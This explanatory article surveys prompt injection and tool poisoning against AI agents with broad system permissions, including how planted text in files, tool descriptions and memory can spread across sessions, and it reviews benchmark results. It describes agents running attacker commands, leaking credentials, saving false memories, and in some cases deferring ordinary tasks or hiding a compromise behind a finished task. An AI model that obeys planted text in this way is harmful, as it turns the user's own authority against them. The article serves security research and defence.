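# Prompt injection and tool poisoning as causes of cascading failure in AI agents with broad system permissions

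## How text an agent reads can become action on a computer

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model's output then follows that text instead of the user's wishes. In tool poisoning, the attacker puts the text in the description of an outside tool the model can use, or in the tool's reply. An attack on a chatbot usually leads to a bad answer, but an attack on an AI agent with access to a computer can lead to a deleted file or a leaked password, and one wrong action can set off more.

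An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can call tools and act on the results. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) use much the same definition in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. Many agents hold broad system permissions, meaning they can read and write files, run commands and use stored credentials (saved passwords, access keys, login tokens) with the rights of the user's account. In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, a paper about an open-source agent of this kind, Li, Li and Li (2026) attribute the danger to the combination of untrusted content, the ability to continue a task unprompted, support for extensions, and access to files and credentials, each of which is manageable alone. The paper is a design argument without experiments, but its description fits many other agents too.

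*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the name "prompt injection" to 2022. It links to two early write-ups, a blog post of 12 September 2022 by the programmer Simon Willison and an account by the company Preamble of the weakness in OpenAI's GPT-3. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the application will read later, such as a web page, an email or a file. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV for the recruiter's screening software to obey. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, credits Perez and Ribeiro with the first systematic treatment of direct attacks, in 2022, and Greshake and colleagues with the extension to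 poisoned documents, in 2023. The indirect form is now the main concern for agents because most of what they do is read other people's text.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls and applies permission rules. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

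When a user sends Codex a request, the harness and OpenAI's server add it to a list of items before the model receives it. The list starts with a system message, the definitions of all available tools and some general instructions. Next is a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask before running a command. The user's standing instructions, which Codex gathers from several places, follow, then a note of the current folder and finally the request. The server turns the list into tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model works with, and the model generates new tokens in reply.

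The model's reply may be a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. For example, a call might name the shell tool, which runs commands, and give it a command that prints a file. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the list and sends everything back to the model for another pass. Bolin says an agent could make hundreds of calls in one turn.

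The context window is the single stream of text that the model reads on each pass, and it only grows until it reaches its maximum length. In Codex, each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a paragraph read from a file at the third call is still there at the thirtieth. When the stream gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version of the conversation. This may remove a planted paragraph or keep its gist, since the shorter version draws on whatever the conversation contained.

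Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, draw nearly the same loop for agents in general and sort its inputs by trust. They treat the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, and tool results as untrusted because these come from an environment the agent does not fully control. Material from retrieval databases and training sets falls somewhere between, and all of these inputs end up in the same context.

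### Instructions and data in one stream

Older software had a similar problem, which developers have largely solved. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer fixes the command in advance and leaves a slot for the surname, and the database engine never treats the contents of that slot as a command. David C argues that a language model has no such slot. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and at that level there is no distinction between instructions and data.

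The stream does carry labels. Every message in Codex has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), and a tool's output arrives as a separate type of item. Developers train models to give some labels more weight than others, which helps, but a label is still only more input to the same prediction. It can make a continuation more or less likely but cannot rule it out, whereas the database engine's rule holds every time. Wang and colleagues describe a competition for attention (the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it generates the next one), in which planted text can draw weight away from the system prompt.

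An agent that ignored every instruction arriving as data would fail at a lot of ordinary work. Someone who asks an agent to set up a project expects it to follow the project's setup file. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarise an entry in a bug tracker and finds that the entry depends on another; a good agent changes its plan and reads that one too. They also point out that a tool's documentation has to influence the agent, or the agent could never learn to use the tool. In their view, the hard part is defining when such influence is harmful and then telling it apart from the useful kind. Wang and colleagues complain that many defences look good in tests because the tests leave out tasks where the agent needs to act on what it finds.

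### Tool descriptions and tool outputs

Most agents get extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them to outside programs and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the main developer kits had close to half a billion downloads a month when its maintainers released the current version on 28 July 2026.

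Under the Model Context Protocol, a separate program called the server offers tools, and the agent's harness connects to it as a client. The protocol's specification page, *Tools* (2026), describes two exchanges between them. In the first, the client asks for a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments it takes. The harness puts these into the context window so that the model can choose a tool. In the second, the client calls a tool and the server returns a result, which also goes into the context window. Failed calls also add text, because the specification recommends passing the tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct itself.

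An attacker who controls a server, or the data behind it, can therefore put text in a tool's description or in its output. The model reads a poisoned description even if it never uses the tool. *SEAL* (2026) cites an attack called MCP-ITP in which the description of one tool steers the agent into misusing other, harmless tools while the poisoned one goes unused. A poisoned output has no effect until the agent calls the tool, but it can come from a tool that works correctly, such as a web search that returns a malicious page.

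Users can't easily catch a poisoned description. *mcp tool poisoning* (2025), a security researcher's write-up of his own experiments, notes that applications typically hide tool descriptions from users. A server can also change its list of tools after the user has approved it. On his blog, Willison relays an example of a tool that looks safe when the user approves it but a week later is sending the user's access keys to an attacker.

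The Model Context Protocol standard addresses this mostly through advice. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but leaves the design of that step to whoever builds the application. It also requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which describe the tool's behaviour, as untrusted unless the server is trusted. That rule is sound for a program, but it is less clear what it would mean for a model, which has to read the descriptions to pick a tool.

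The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. Later definitions differ. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) limits the term to instructions in a tool's metadata, such as its description and parameters, while *SEAL* also includes returned content. Both treat tool poisoning as a type of indirect prompt injection. Here the term has the wider sense, with "description" or "output" added where the difference matters. It often does, because a test of poisoned descriptions reveals little about an agent that uses only trusted tools to read untrusted pages.

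Some people call tool poisoning "tool-node poisoning". The literature mostly uses the shorter term, as in the title of *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) and in the MCP risk list of OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. The word "node" comes from the graphs developers often use to wire an agent's work, in which nodes are steps and arrows carry data and control between them. *Agentproof* (2026) formally defines eight kinds of node, including one for tools, one for language models and one for human approval. If a tool node is poisoned, everything downstream of it is at risk. This description suits fixed workflows best. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) explains that an agent that organises its work by free-form prompting has no fixed route and may loop or skip a step. Nobody can draw the downstream nodes for such an agent in advance.

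### One planted file in six stages

A developer asks an agent on a laptop to summarise a project. One file in the project folder came from an outside contributor and contains a passage meant for agents, which the developer has never read.

To write the summary the user requested, the agent needs to read only one folder. But even before anything goes wrong, it has the full rights of the user's account, so it can also read the rest of the disk, write to most of it, run programs and use any saved login. The harness doesn't usually limit these rights to what the request needs, and doing so automatically would be hard because the request is a sentence in English.

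As the agent works through the folder, the harness adds each file's text, including the planted passage, to the context window. Read access lets the attacker's text in and also determines which private material could later be sent out.

On its next pass, the model processes the developer's request and the planted passage together. It may treat the passage as ordinary prose and generate the next step of the summary. If the attack works, it instead generates a step that follows the planted passage, such as opening a settings file unrelated to the project. No file has changed so far, and the developer may see nothing odd. At this point, a model without tools could at worst write a skewed summary, which is how Li and colleagues distinguish a text-only system from an agent.

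The harness runs any well-formed tool call unless a permission rule or the developer stops it. The possible damage depends on the tools. An attacker can do little with a tool that only lists calendar entries but a great deal with command execution, because a command can do nearly anything the account can do. Stored credentials extend the effects beyond the laptop, because a code repository or cloud service that receives a valid login cannot detect that a stranger's text prompted it. Protections may also cover only some tools. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, which limits access to files and the network, but Bolin states that tools from MCP servers fall outside it and have to enforce their own limits.

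**Writing to disk.** A read-only agent loses the attacker's text when the session closes, but if an agent can write to disk, the manipulation can outlast the task. The summary it saves may repeat part of the planted passage. The agent may also alter the project's files, which colleagues will copy to their own machines, or its persistent memory, meaning the notes, rules and configuration files it saves and reads again in later sessions.

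**Rereading.** Days later, the developer starts a new session with an empty context window, and the harness loads the saved notes, which include the planted text or a paraphrase of it. The agent now reads that text from its own memory, with no sign of where it originated, and deleting the contributor's file would no longer help. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, attributes this weakness to a memory store that doesn't check the integrity or origin of its contents, so anyone who can get text into it can change what the agent does later.

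This last stage may need little from a person, as in OpenClaw. When Ge examined its code in March 2026, the agent stored its memory as text files on disk and, by default, started itself every 30 minutes to work unprompted. It also inserted a file of behavioural rules into the system prompt at every call to the model. If an attack altered such a file, the attacker's words would reach the model as part of the system prompt, which models learn to weigh most heavily.

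A user can suffer most of this harm without any attacker. Li and colleagues keep a separate category for an agent that misreads a vague request and deletes the wrong files with the user's full rights. The distinction matters when people count incidents, because the damage from an accident can look the same as the damage from an attack.

### When one deception becomes a cascade

A cascade is a failure in which one manipulated step causes further wrong steps, or wrong behaviour in later sessions, on other machines or in other agents. This causal link defines a cascade, regardless of how much damage results. If an agent saves a false note and gives wrong answers for a month because of it, the failure is a cascade even if the damage is slight. An agent that reads a planted file and deletes a thousand documents with one command has done serious harm, but this is not a cascade because the deletion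 caused no further wrong steps.

Within a single task, errors spread through the context window. The model bases each new step on the text of earlier ones, so it relies on a wrong result from the fourth call when it makes the fifth, even if it never again acts directly on the planted passage. This spread normally stops when the task ends.

Injected text can spread across sessions only if it is saved somewhere that outlasts the task, usually in a file. This requires write access and a harness that loads saved text automatically, and the spread continues until somebody finds the text and removes it. According to Li and colleagues, this happens when the agent assembles its context from old notes and history, and when it stores logs and other records that later sessions reuse.

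Poisoned text can spread between agents through anything they share, such as messages, a code repository or a document store. Ge describes the worst case, in which several agents read from and write to the same knowledge base. An agent that reads a poisoned entry can write new poisoned entries, which other agents may then read and spread further. Ge presents this as a threat model and does not measure it. Whether the spread would grow depends on how many other agents each affected agent affects, which needs to be tested by experiment.

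Spread to other machines can accompany any of these. It needs stored credentials that work elsewhere, or a shared folder that another computer trusts.

### The confused deputy

The developer's account had permission to do everything the agent did in the example, so no break-in was needed. In computer security, this is called the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* tells what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

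Engineers at Tymshare wanted their compiler to record statistics on its own use, so they gave it permission to write files in the system directory where it was stored. That directory also held the company's billing file. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user who had learned the billing file's name entered it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

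Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given write. A check inside the compiler would have helped little, since it would have needed a list of every sensitive file, including files that did not exist yet. Tymshare tried a system call that let the program switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user could then have given the compiler only access that the user already had.

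An agent is in the compiler's position because it has its user's authority but takes some of its directions from text written by people who have none. *Ring-0 by Default* treats indirect prompt injection as a confused deputy in the original sense and expects known defences to apply. David C is more pessimistic. The compiler never mistook a file name for a command, and engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he regards a language model as "inherently confusable". He advises choosing an agent's tools on the assumption that an attacker has direct access to them. Both positions still rely on limits outside the model rather than on a model that cannot be fooled.

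Attempts at a formal definition run into the same problem. Ge writes an agent's behaviour as a function f(x, s), which takes an input x and the state of the system s and gives a sequence of tool calls. The attacker adds text δ to the end of x to make a new input, x′ = x ∥ δ. The attack succeeds if f(x′, s) differs from f(x, s) and contains at least one call outside the set that the agent has authority to make. With broad permissions, few calls can meet the second condition. If the authorised set is a list of tools and the user has allowed all of them, no call can fall outside it, and an email that sends private files to a stranger counts as authorised. The definition needs the set of calls that the particular task justifies. Ge accepts that nobody can write out such a set for tasks described in ordinary language, and substitutes a second model that judges whether each call fits the original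 request.

### What an attack success rate counts

Most of the evidence on these attacks comes as an attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Both numbers depend on the experimenter's decisions.

An attack might be counted as successful when the model generates the attacker's tool call, when the harness runs it, or when the data leaves the machine. This choice can change the measured success rate considerably. As a hypothetical, if each of the five transitions in the six-stage example succeeds 80 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones did, an experimenter who scores the attack at the tool call, after three transitions, gets 0.8³, or 51 per cent. With the same agent and attack, an experimenter who waits for the saved text to come back in a later session gets 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent.

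Failed attacks need the same scrutiny. In *MCPTox* (2025), a test of poisoned tool descriptions on real MCP servers, the agent still called the poisoned tool in 18.9 per cent of the attacks scored as unsuccessful. The attacker had not reached the goal that the test defined, but few users would call that outcome safe. Ge warns that the difference between his own figures and one benchmark's is meaningless, because his measure how often a judge model blocks a bad call, while the benchmark measures how often an attack compromises an agent from start to finish.

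Experimenters also count attempts in different ways. They may or may not include runs in which the agent never opened the planted file. Some count each try separately, and others count a scenario as a successful attack if any of several tries works. If one try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 5 per cent and k = 20, this is 64 per cent, so the success rates in two accurate reports on the same agent could differ by a factor of nearly thirteen.

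Real attackers also learn from their failures, and treating their tries as independent ignores this. Ge tests only static attacks, which the experimenter fixes in advance. He leaves adaptive attacks, which change in response to the system being tested, to later work. A low success rate for static attacks is encouraging about those attacks, but it is weak evidence of how well the system would resist an attacker who can keep trying.

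## Controlled tests of single agents with tools, files and a desktop

A prompt-injection benchmark is a set of test cases that researchers run on many agents under the same conditions. In each case, the agent gets an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, and the experimenter plants text in something the agent will probably read. The planted text asks for a target action that the user never wanted. When the run ends, a program or a second model checks whether the agent took the target action, and usually also whether it finished the user's task.

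*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern that later benchmarks follow or react against. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and an online bank. Its tools are small functions that read and change stored data, so a payment only adds a line to a list of transactions. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairs every task with every goal in the same setting. This gives 629 cases, with 40 × 6 for the workspace, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for the bank. In one bank case, the user wants a bill paid and the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account.

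Each task and each attacker goal has its own checking function, which inspects the data after the run. If the transactions include a transfer to the attacker, the attack counts as successful, whatever the agent told the user. An earlier benchmark used a language model to simulate the tools and grade the results. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because text that fools the agent might also fool the grader.

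The checks produce three figures: the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the attack success rate. The last two can both be high, because an agent may complete the user's task, such as paying a bill, and also send money to the attacker. In 2024, no model completed more than 66 per cent of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks on the best performers succeeded in fewer than 25 per cent of cases. Most models' completion rates fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack. The more capable models were easier to attack, possibly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's request after accepting it. These models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others of that generation) are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

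### Successors to AgentDojo

Researchers still report results on AgentDojo, which no single benchmark has replaced. They now usually use version 1.2.1, which has 949 cases according to *SecOPD* (2026). The added cases are all in the workspace setting, which grew from 240 cases to 560. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested GPT-5 on AgentDojo in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* and found that attacks tuned on small open models did not transfer to it.

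Newer benchmarks are designed to fix particular faults in earlier ones. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. An agent could therefore score well by planning everything in advance and ignoring any instruction it met later. AgentDyn's 60 tasks cover shopping, GitHub and daily errands, and take an average of 7.1 steps, against 3.5 in AgentDojo. Each task also contains at least one legitimate instruction from a third party that the agent has to follow, such as a checkout page that requires a login first. Pairing the tasks with the attackers' goals produces 560 test cases.

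Flaws in scoring are harder to fix. Wang and colleagues found that four of the five benchmarks they compared rely mainly on a pass-or-fail check of the final state or the tool call. If an agent searches for the attacker's file but runs out of turns before sending it, such a check counts the attack as a failure.

### INFUSE: 40 long tasks on a command line

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark, gave each model a command line instead of a set of ready-made tools and let it run one command per turn. The model could read files, edit code, install packages or contact a server, much as a coding agent on a developer's laptop can.

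The 40 tasks are jobs developers might well delegate, such as fixing a bug, setting up a project's dependencies or deploying a service. Depending on the task, the agent has 20 to 60 turns and a budget of 1 to 3 US dollars. Every run takes place in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files and restricted network access, so stolen data never reaches an attacker.

The 56 attack scenarios cover stealing data (11), tampering with data (13), gaining extra privileges (12), corrupting the system or disabling its safeguards (10), and introducing malicious software (10). The experimenters planted text in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives, and paired an attack with a task only where the task offered a suitable place for it. Across 19 models, this produced 26,220 attacked runs without any added defence.

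Nguyen and colleagues scored each run in two ways. A heuristic check, which is a set of fixed rules, looks for concrete traces such as an altered login file or a request to the attacker's server. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the record of the run and decides whether the planted text influenced what the agent did. An agent that notices the text, or even quotes it, does not count as compromised unless it also acts on it. On average, the judge found a compromise in 19.6 per cent of runs and the heuristic check in 15.4 per cent. The averages hide a wide range, as these figures (all percentages) from Nguyen and colleagues show:

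| Model | Compromised (judge) | Compromised (heuristic) | Task completed, no attack | Task completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9 | 36.2 | 92.5 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.8 | 27.1 | 77.5 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 92.5 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6 | 19.6 | 92.5 | 87.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 75.0 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.4 | 5.6 | 65.0 | 63.3 |
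| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2 | 11.4 | 62.5 | 42.5 |
| Average of all models | 19.6 | 15.4 | 63.2 | 51.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest judged rate in the study, 3.2 per cent, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness because many of its runs hit the spending limit and stopped early. No model openly refused in more than 1 per cent of runs, so agents almost never stopped an attack by recognising the text and declining to go on.

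The two scores disagree on about 11 per cent of runs. In most of these, the judge flagged a compromise and the heuristic check did not. The researchers read 50 of the disputed runs and found that the usual reason was partial compliance, in which the agent began to pursue the attacker's goal but never produced the file or request needed to match a rule. When only the heuristic check flagged a compromise, the agent had usually done something innocent that matched a rule.

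The judge also makes mistakes. Three people labelled 219 runs without seeing its verdicts, and it missed 24 of the 60 runs in which they agreed that the agent had complied. The researchers deliberately chose nearly half of these runs because different judge models disagreed on them, so the miss rate can't be extrapolated to the whole study. On a larger sample of 2,996 runs, a majority vote of three judge models gave a slightly lower rate than GPT-4o-mini alone (17.6 against 19.5 per cent). The true average could therefore be somewhat above or below 19.6 per cent.

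The judged rate depends as much on the task as on the model. Averaged across models, it ranges from 4.6 per cent for an image-processing task to 51.6 per cent for a technical writing task. Models were not consistently more cautious on security tasks, and on one of these the rate was 49.1 per cent.

### Useful work lost under attack

An attack that fails to reach its goal can still do harm by disrupting the agent's task. In INFUSE, the average share of tasks completed fell under attack from 63.2 to 51.3 per cent by the judge's assessment, and from 35.8 to 31.1 per cent by executable tests. The judge's figures slightly overstate the loss because the average under attack includes Claude 3 Haiku, a weak model with no unattacked runs. Without it, the average under attack is 52.7 per cent, a loss of about 10 points.

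These averages cover all attacked runs, whether or not the attack succeeded, so they don't directly show how much work is lost when attacks fail. The published numbers do allow a rough bound for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task completion rate fell by 22.4 percentage points under attack. The judge found a compromise in only 8.4 per cent of its attacked runs. Even if all of those runs would otherwise have succeeded, they explain at most 8.4 points of the loss, so at least 14 points must come from runs in which the judge found no compromise. The bound is uncertain because the judge misses some compromises and the unattacked figure rests on a single run of each of the 40 tasks, so each task is worth 2.5 points. Still, 14 points is large enough that some of the loss in those runs is probably real.

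GPT-5, by contrast, followed planted text in about a quarter of its runs and still completed the user's task in 94.3 per cent of them, slightly more than without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues report that it often treated the planted instructions as routine first steps, carried them out, and did the user's task as well. This is arguably worse for the user than an unfinished task, because someone who checks only whether the work is finished would find nothing wrong.

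### Agents that never meet the planted text

An attack may fail because the agent read the planted text and resisted it, or because it never opened the file. Most benchmarks report one number for both. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, May 2026) separated them by varying which tool's output carried the planted text. An agent can complete each of the study's 20 scenarios with three tool calls in order. The attack succeeds if the attacker's address, file or other target appears in the arguments of a real tool call.

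GPT-4o mini followed the planted text in 60 per cent of runs when it arrived with the first tool's output, 20 per cent with the second and 10 per cent with the third. The counts from Rashidi show why:

| Position of the planted text | Followed | Met and resisted | Never met |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool call | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Second tool call | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Third tool call | 2 | 5 | 13 |

The agent often finished early and never reached the later tools. In the runs where it encountered the injected text, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. Success may still decline with position, but with only seven runs at each of the later two positions, the difference could easily be chance. Attacks placed at a fourth or fifth call never succeeded, as expected for tasks that need only three calls.

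Rashidi concludes that position is the dominant factor and that cleaning only the first tool's output would have stopped two thirds of the successful attacks. This holds for three-step tasks that the agent tends to cut short. A coding agent that must read thirty files to finish its task can't stop early in the same way, and the first file is no more likely than the others to be poisoned. INFUSE's longer tasks provide a partial check. Models that took more steps in unattacked runs tended to have higher compromise rates (a correlation of about 0.5), but within any one model, longer runs were no more likely to end in a compromise. The number of steps alone therefore doesn't seem to explain much.

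An agent can also appear to resist injection because it does little. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the planted texts in Rashidi's study, partly because it resisted them and partly because it called few tools. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reported an attack success rate of zero for the same model on AgentDojo under the standard system prompt, but the records showed that it often put off vaguely worded financial tasks instead of doing them. To reduce this effect, the experimenters then told it that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. Such a cautious agent is safer in a sense, but its users might soon give it the same instruction to get their tasks done.

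### Poisoned tool descriptions

*MCPTox* plants the attacker's text in tool descriptions, whereas the tests described so far plant it in what the agent reads while it works. The benchmark uses 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. In each of 1,348 cases, the experimenters added one invented tool with a poisoned description to the model's prompt, then gave the model a harmless request. They counted the attack as successful if the model then used a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted, such as reading a private key or changing the recipient of an email.

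In tests of 20 model settings in 2025, the average attack success rate was 36.5 per cent. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8 per cent. No model refused in more than 3 per cent of cases. The experimenters scored the call that the model proposed, not its consequences, so a permission rule or an alert user might have stopped some of these attacks. They also excluded invalid outputs from the denominator, which raises the rate for models that produce many of them.

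*MCPTox* also includes a smaller experiment in which attack texts written for tool outputs almost never worked when moved into a tool's description. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) found otherwise in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*. They ran 13 models on AgentDojo and put the same text either in a tool's output or in its description. The average success rate was 37.5 per cent for outputs and 31.5 per cent for descriptions. The two studies used different texts and mostly different models, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

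The models varied widely around these averages. Gemini 3 Flash followed the text in 8.8 per cent of cases when it was in an output and 74.6 per cent when it was in a description. For GPT-4.1 the rates were 54.9 and 6.8 per cent. GPT-5.4, like Gemini 3 Flash, was much weaker against descriptions, by 29.4 points. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order depending on where the text was, so a buyer who used a test of outputs to pick the safer of two models would often have picked the wrong one for descriptions. But testing outputs alone did not miss a large weakness in most of the 13 models, and for the median model it understated the worse of the two rates by only 1.4 points.

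### Poisoned project files

Coding agents also read rule files, which contain a project's standing instructions and which developers often copy from the internet. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built AIShellJack to test the effects of malicious rule files. They took rule files from a popular public collection, found a matching code project for each, and added one of 314 attack texts. The texts contained instructions to run commands from an open library that security teams use to test their detection software. The researchers then gave ordinary coding tasks to two widely used editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, running models such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

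The editors ran the attacker's command in 41 to 84 per cent of cases, depending on the combination of editor and model. These rates are among the highest in the literature on agents with real access to a machine, partly because of the study's design. Rule files are meant to instruct the model, so it has better reason to follow them than a stray sentence in a web page. Liu and colleagues also set the editors to run commands without asking, and defend this as common practice among developers. They counted an attack as successful if the command ran, whether it stole a password or only listed some system settings.

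INFUSE allows a rough comparison with newer models, since it also plants text in project and configuration files and lets the agent run commands unprompted. Its rates are mostly lower, but its agents encountered the text during their work rather than as standing instructions, so the difference can't be attributed to better models alone. Rule files also persist after the session ends, and studying the effects of that requires a different kind of experiment.

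### Agents with system-level access

In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (April 2026) tested OpenClaw, the open-source agent that starts itself every 30 minutes, and five of its commercial versions: AutoClaw, QClaw, KimiClaw, MaxClaw and ArkClaw. The 205 test cases cover 13 stages of a typical computer intrusion, from gathering information to stealing data and causing damage. Overall success rates ranged from 16.0 per cent for MaxClaw to 54.9 per cent for QClaw, with OpenClaw at about 19 per cent.

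Most of the cases appear to give the agent a risky instruction directly rather than hiding it in a file or web page, so these are not injection rates. They are better evidence of what an agent will do once someone controls it, which matters for the later stages of an attack, but they don't show how an attacker gains that control.

The totals also depend heavily on which actions count as attacks. The agents complied most often with requests to explore a system or network, many of which an administrator might routinely make. For OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 mini, the two exploratory categories account for 26 of the 40 successes. It complied in 14 of the other 162 cases, or just under 9 per cent, and never in the categories for stealing credentials or sending data out.

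Two frameworks, OpenClaw and KimiClaw, ran the same model, Kimi K2.5, but OpenClaw complied in 50 of the 205 cases and KimiClaw in 84. The rates differed most for moving to other machines on the network, where OpenClaw complied in 1 of 12 cases and KimiClaw in 8. Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to the software around the model, including how it chains tool calls and how permissive it is. Twelve cases is a small sample, but the overall gap is hard to dismiss, and it means that testing a model alone can't establish how safe an agent built on it is.

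Wang, Gao and colleagues also argue that risk spreads along a chain, with early successes making later ones easier. That is plausible, but they report success rates for separate categories of test case, which can't show that one success caused another.

### Agents that operate a desktop

Some agents operate a computer by viewing images of the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. They can access anything a person at the keyboard could, and they read whatever appears in a window. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) tests these agents on a virtual desktop computer combined with isolated copies of web platforms, so text on a website can lead to damage in the operating system. Like AgentDojo, it checks what the agent executed. It compares itself with earlier work, including OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark by Kuntz and colleagues that also covers both the web and the desktop.

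Recent models do well on RedTeamCUA if the attacker gets only one fixed text. On 50 of its cases, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, measured attack success rates of 4 per cent against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0 per cent against Gemini 3.5 Flash. The rates rose to 24 and 28 per cent when the attacker could make up to ten revised attempts. They counted an attack only if the agent also completed the user's task, so the rates leave out some of the harm, such as when an agent deletes the attacker's chosen file and then crashes.

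### Simulated tools, older models and fixed attacks

Results from a test harness can differ greatly from results in the products people use. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in their own simple harness and replayed them, with the same models, in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4 per cent) worked again. Some of this drop would happen on any rerun, because a set of past successes includes some lucky ones. The replay also left out attacks that had failed the first time and might have succeeded in the commercial products. The replay still suggests that the absolute rates in INFUSE are too high for those two agents, but it does not show by how much.

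Results for older models are a poor guide to newer ones, because these studies found no consistent relationship between a model's capability and its vulnerability. AgentDojo and *MCPTox* both found that more capable models were often easier to attack. In INFUSE, more capable models were, if anything, compromised less often, though the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.28 between a model's score on a general knowledge test and its compromise rate). Larger models did worse within the Qwen family but better within Llama and Gemma. Later releases have since overtaken most of the models tested.

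Fixed attack texts are another weakness. Li, Wen and colleagues built new tasks for AgentDyn, but by default they used a generic attack text from AgentDojo that had already been public for well over a year. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed texts with revised ones on ten defences and found that the fixed texts often made the defences look considerably more effective than they were.

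Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document called for than when the user specified the action, even with some details left open. They suggest that people usually give agents the less precise kind of request, since the point of an agent is to save them the trouble of specifying everything. If so, a benchmark full of precise tasks will understate the risk in ordinary use.

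These rates don't estimate how often attacks happen, because the experimenters planted text in every attacked run. An agent in ordinary use might read thousands of pages without encountering any such text.

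## Experiments on spread across steps, sessions and agents

Benchmarks of single agents usually reset everything after each run, so they can't measure how a wrong step affects a later session or another agent. To study cascades, researchers keep some state between runs, such as a memory store, a project folder or a shared chat, and observe what a fresh session or a second agent does with it. These experiments are much rarer than the benchmarks, and each has its own definition of spread.

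### False memories that wait for a later session

Many assistants save facts about their users and use them in later conversations. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested whether a document could make an assistant save false information about its user, for example that the user prefers a certain brand or wants exported files sent to an outside address. The attacker in their study controls only the document, can't read the memory store, and takes no part in the later conversation. They call the attack sleeper memory poisoning because the false memory has no effect until the assistant retrieves it in response to a later request.

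The attack works only if the assistant writes the false memory, retrieves it in a later session and then acts on it. The end-to-end rate is the product of the three:

end-to-end rate = rate of writing × rate of retrieval × rate of use

Each rate counts only the cases that passed the stage before, so the product is exact and doesn't assume that the stages are independent.

One test used 100 false memories that called for a harmful action, each followed by a later request on a related subject. GPT-5.4 saved 81 of them. A separate model, which selected memories relevant to the new request, retrieved 73 of those 81 (90.1 per cent). The agent then carried out or attempted the harmful action in 63 of those 73 cases (86.3 per cent), which is 63 per cent of the original 100. When the later request was on an unrelated subject, the overall rate was 3 per cent, mainly because the selecting model usually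 left the false memory out. In that condition, GPT-5.4 saved 79 per cent of the false memories, the selecting model retrieved 13.9 per cent of those saved, and the agent carried out or attempted the action in 27.3 per cent of the cases where the memory was retrieved.

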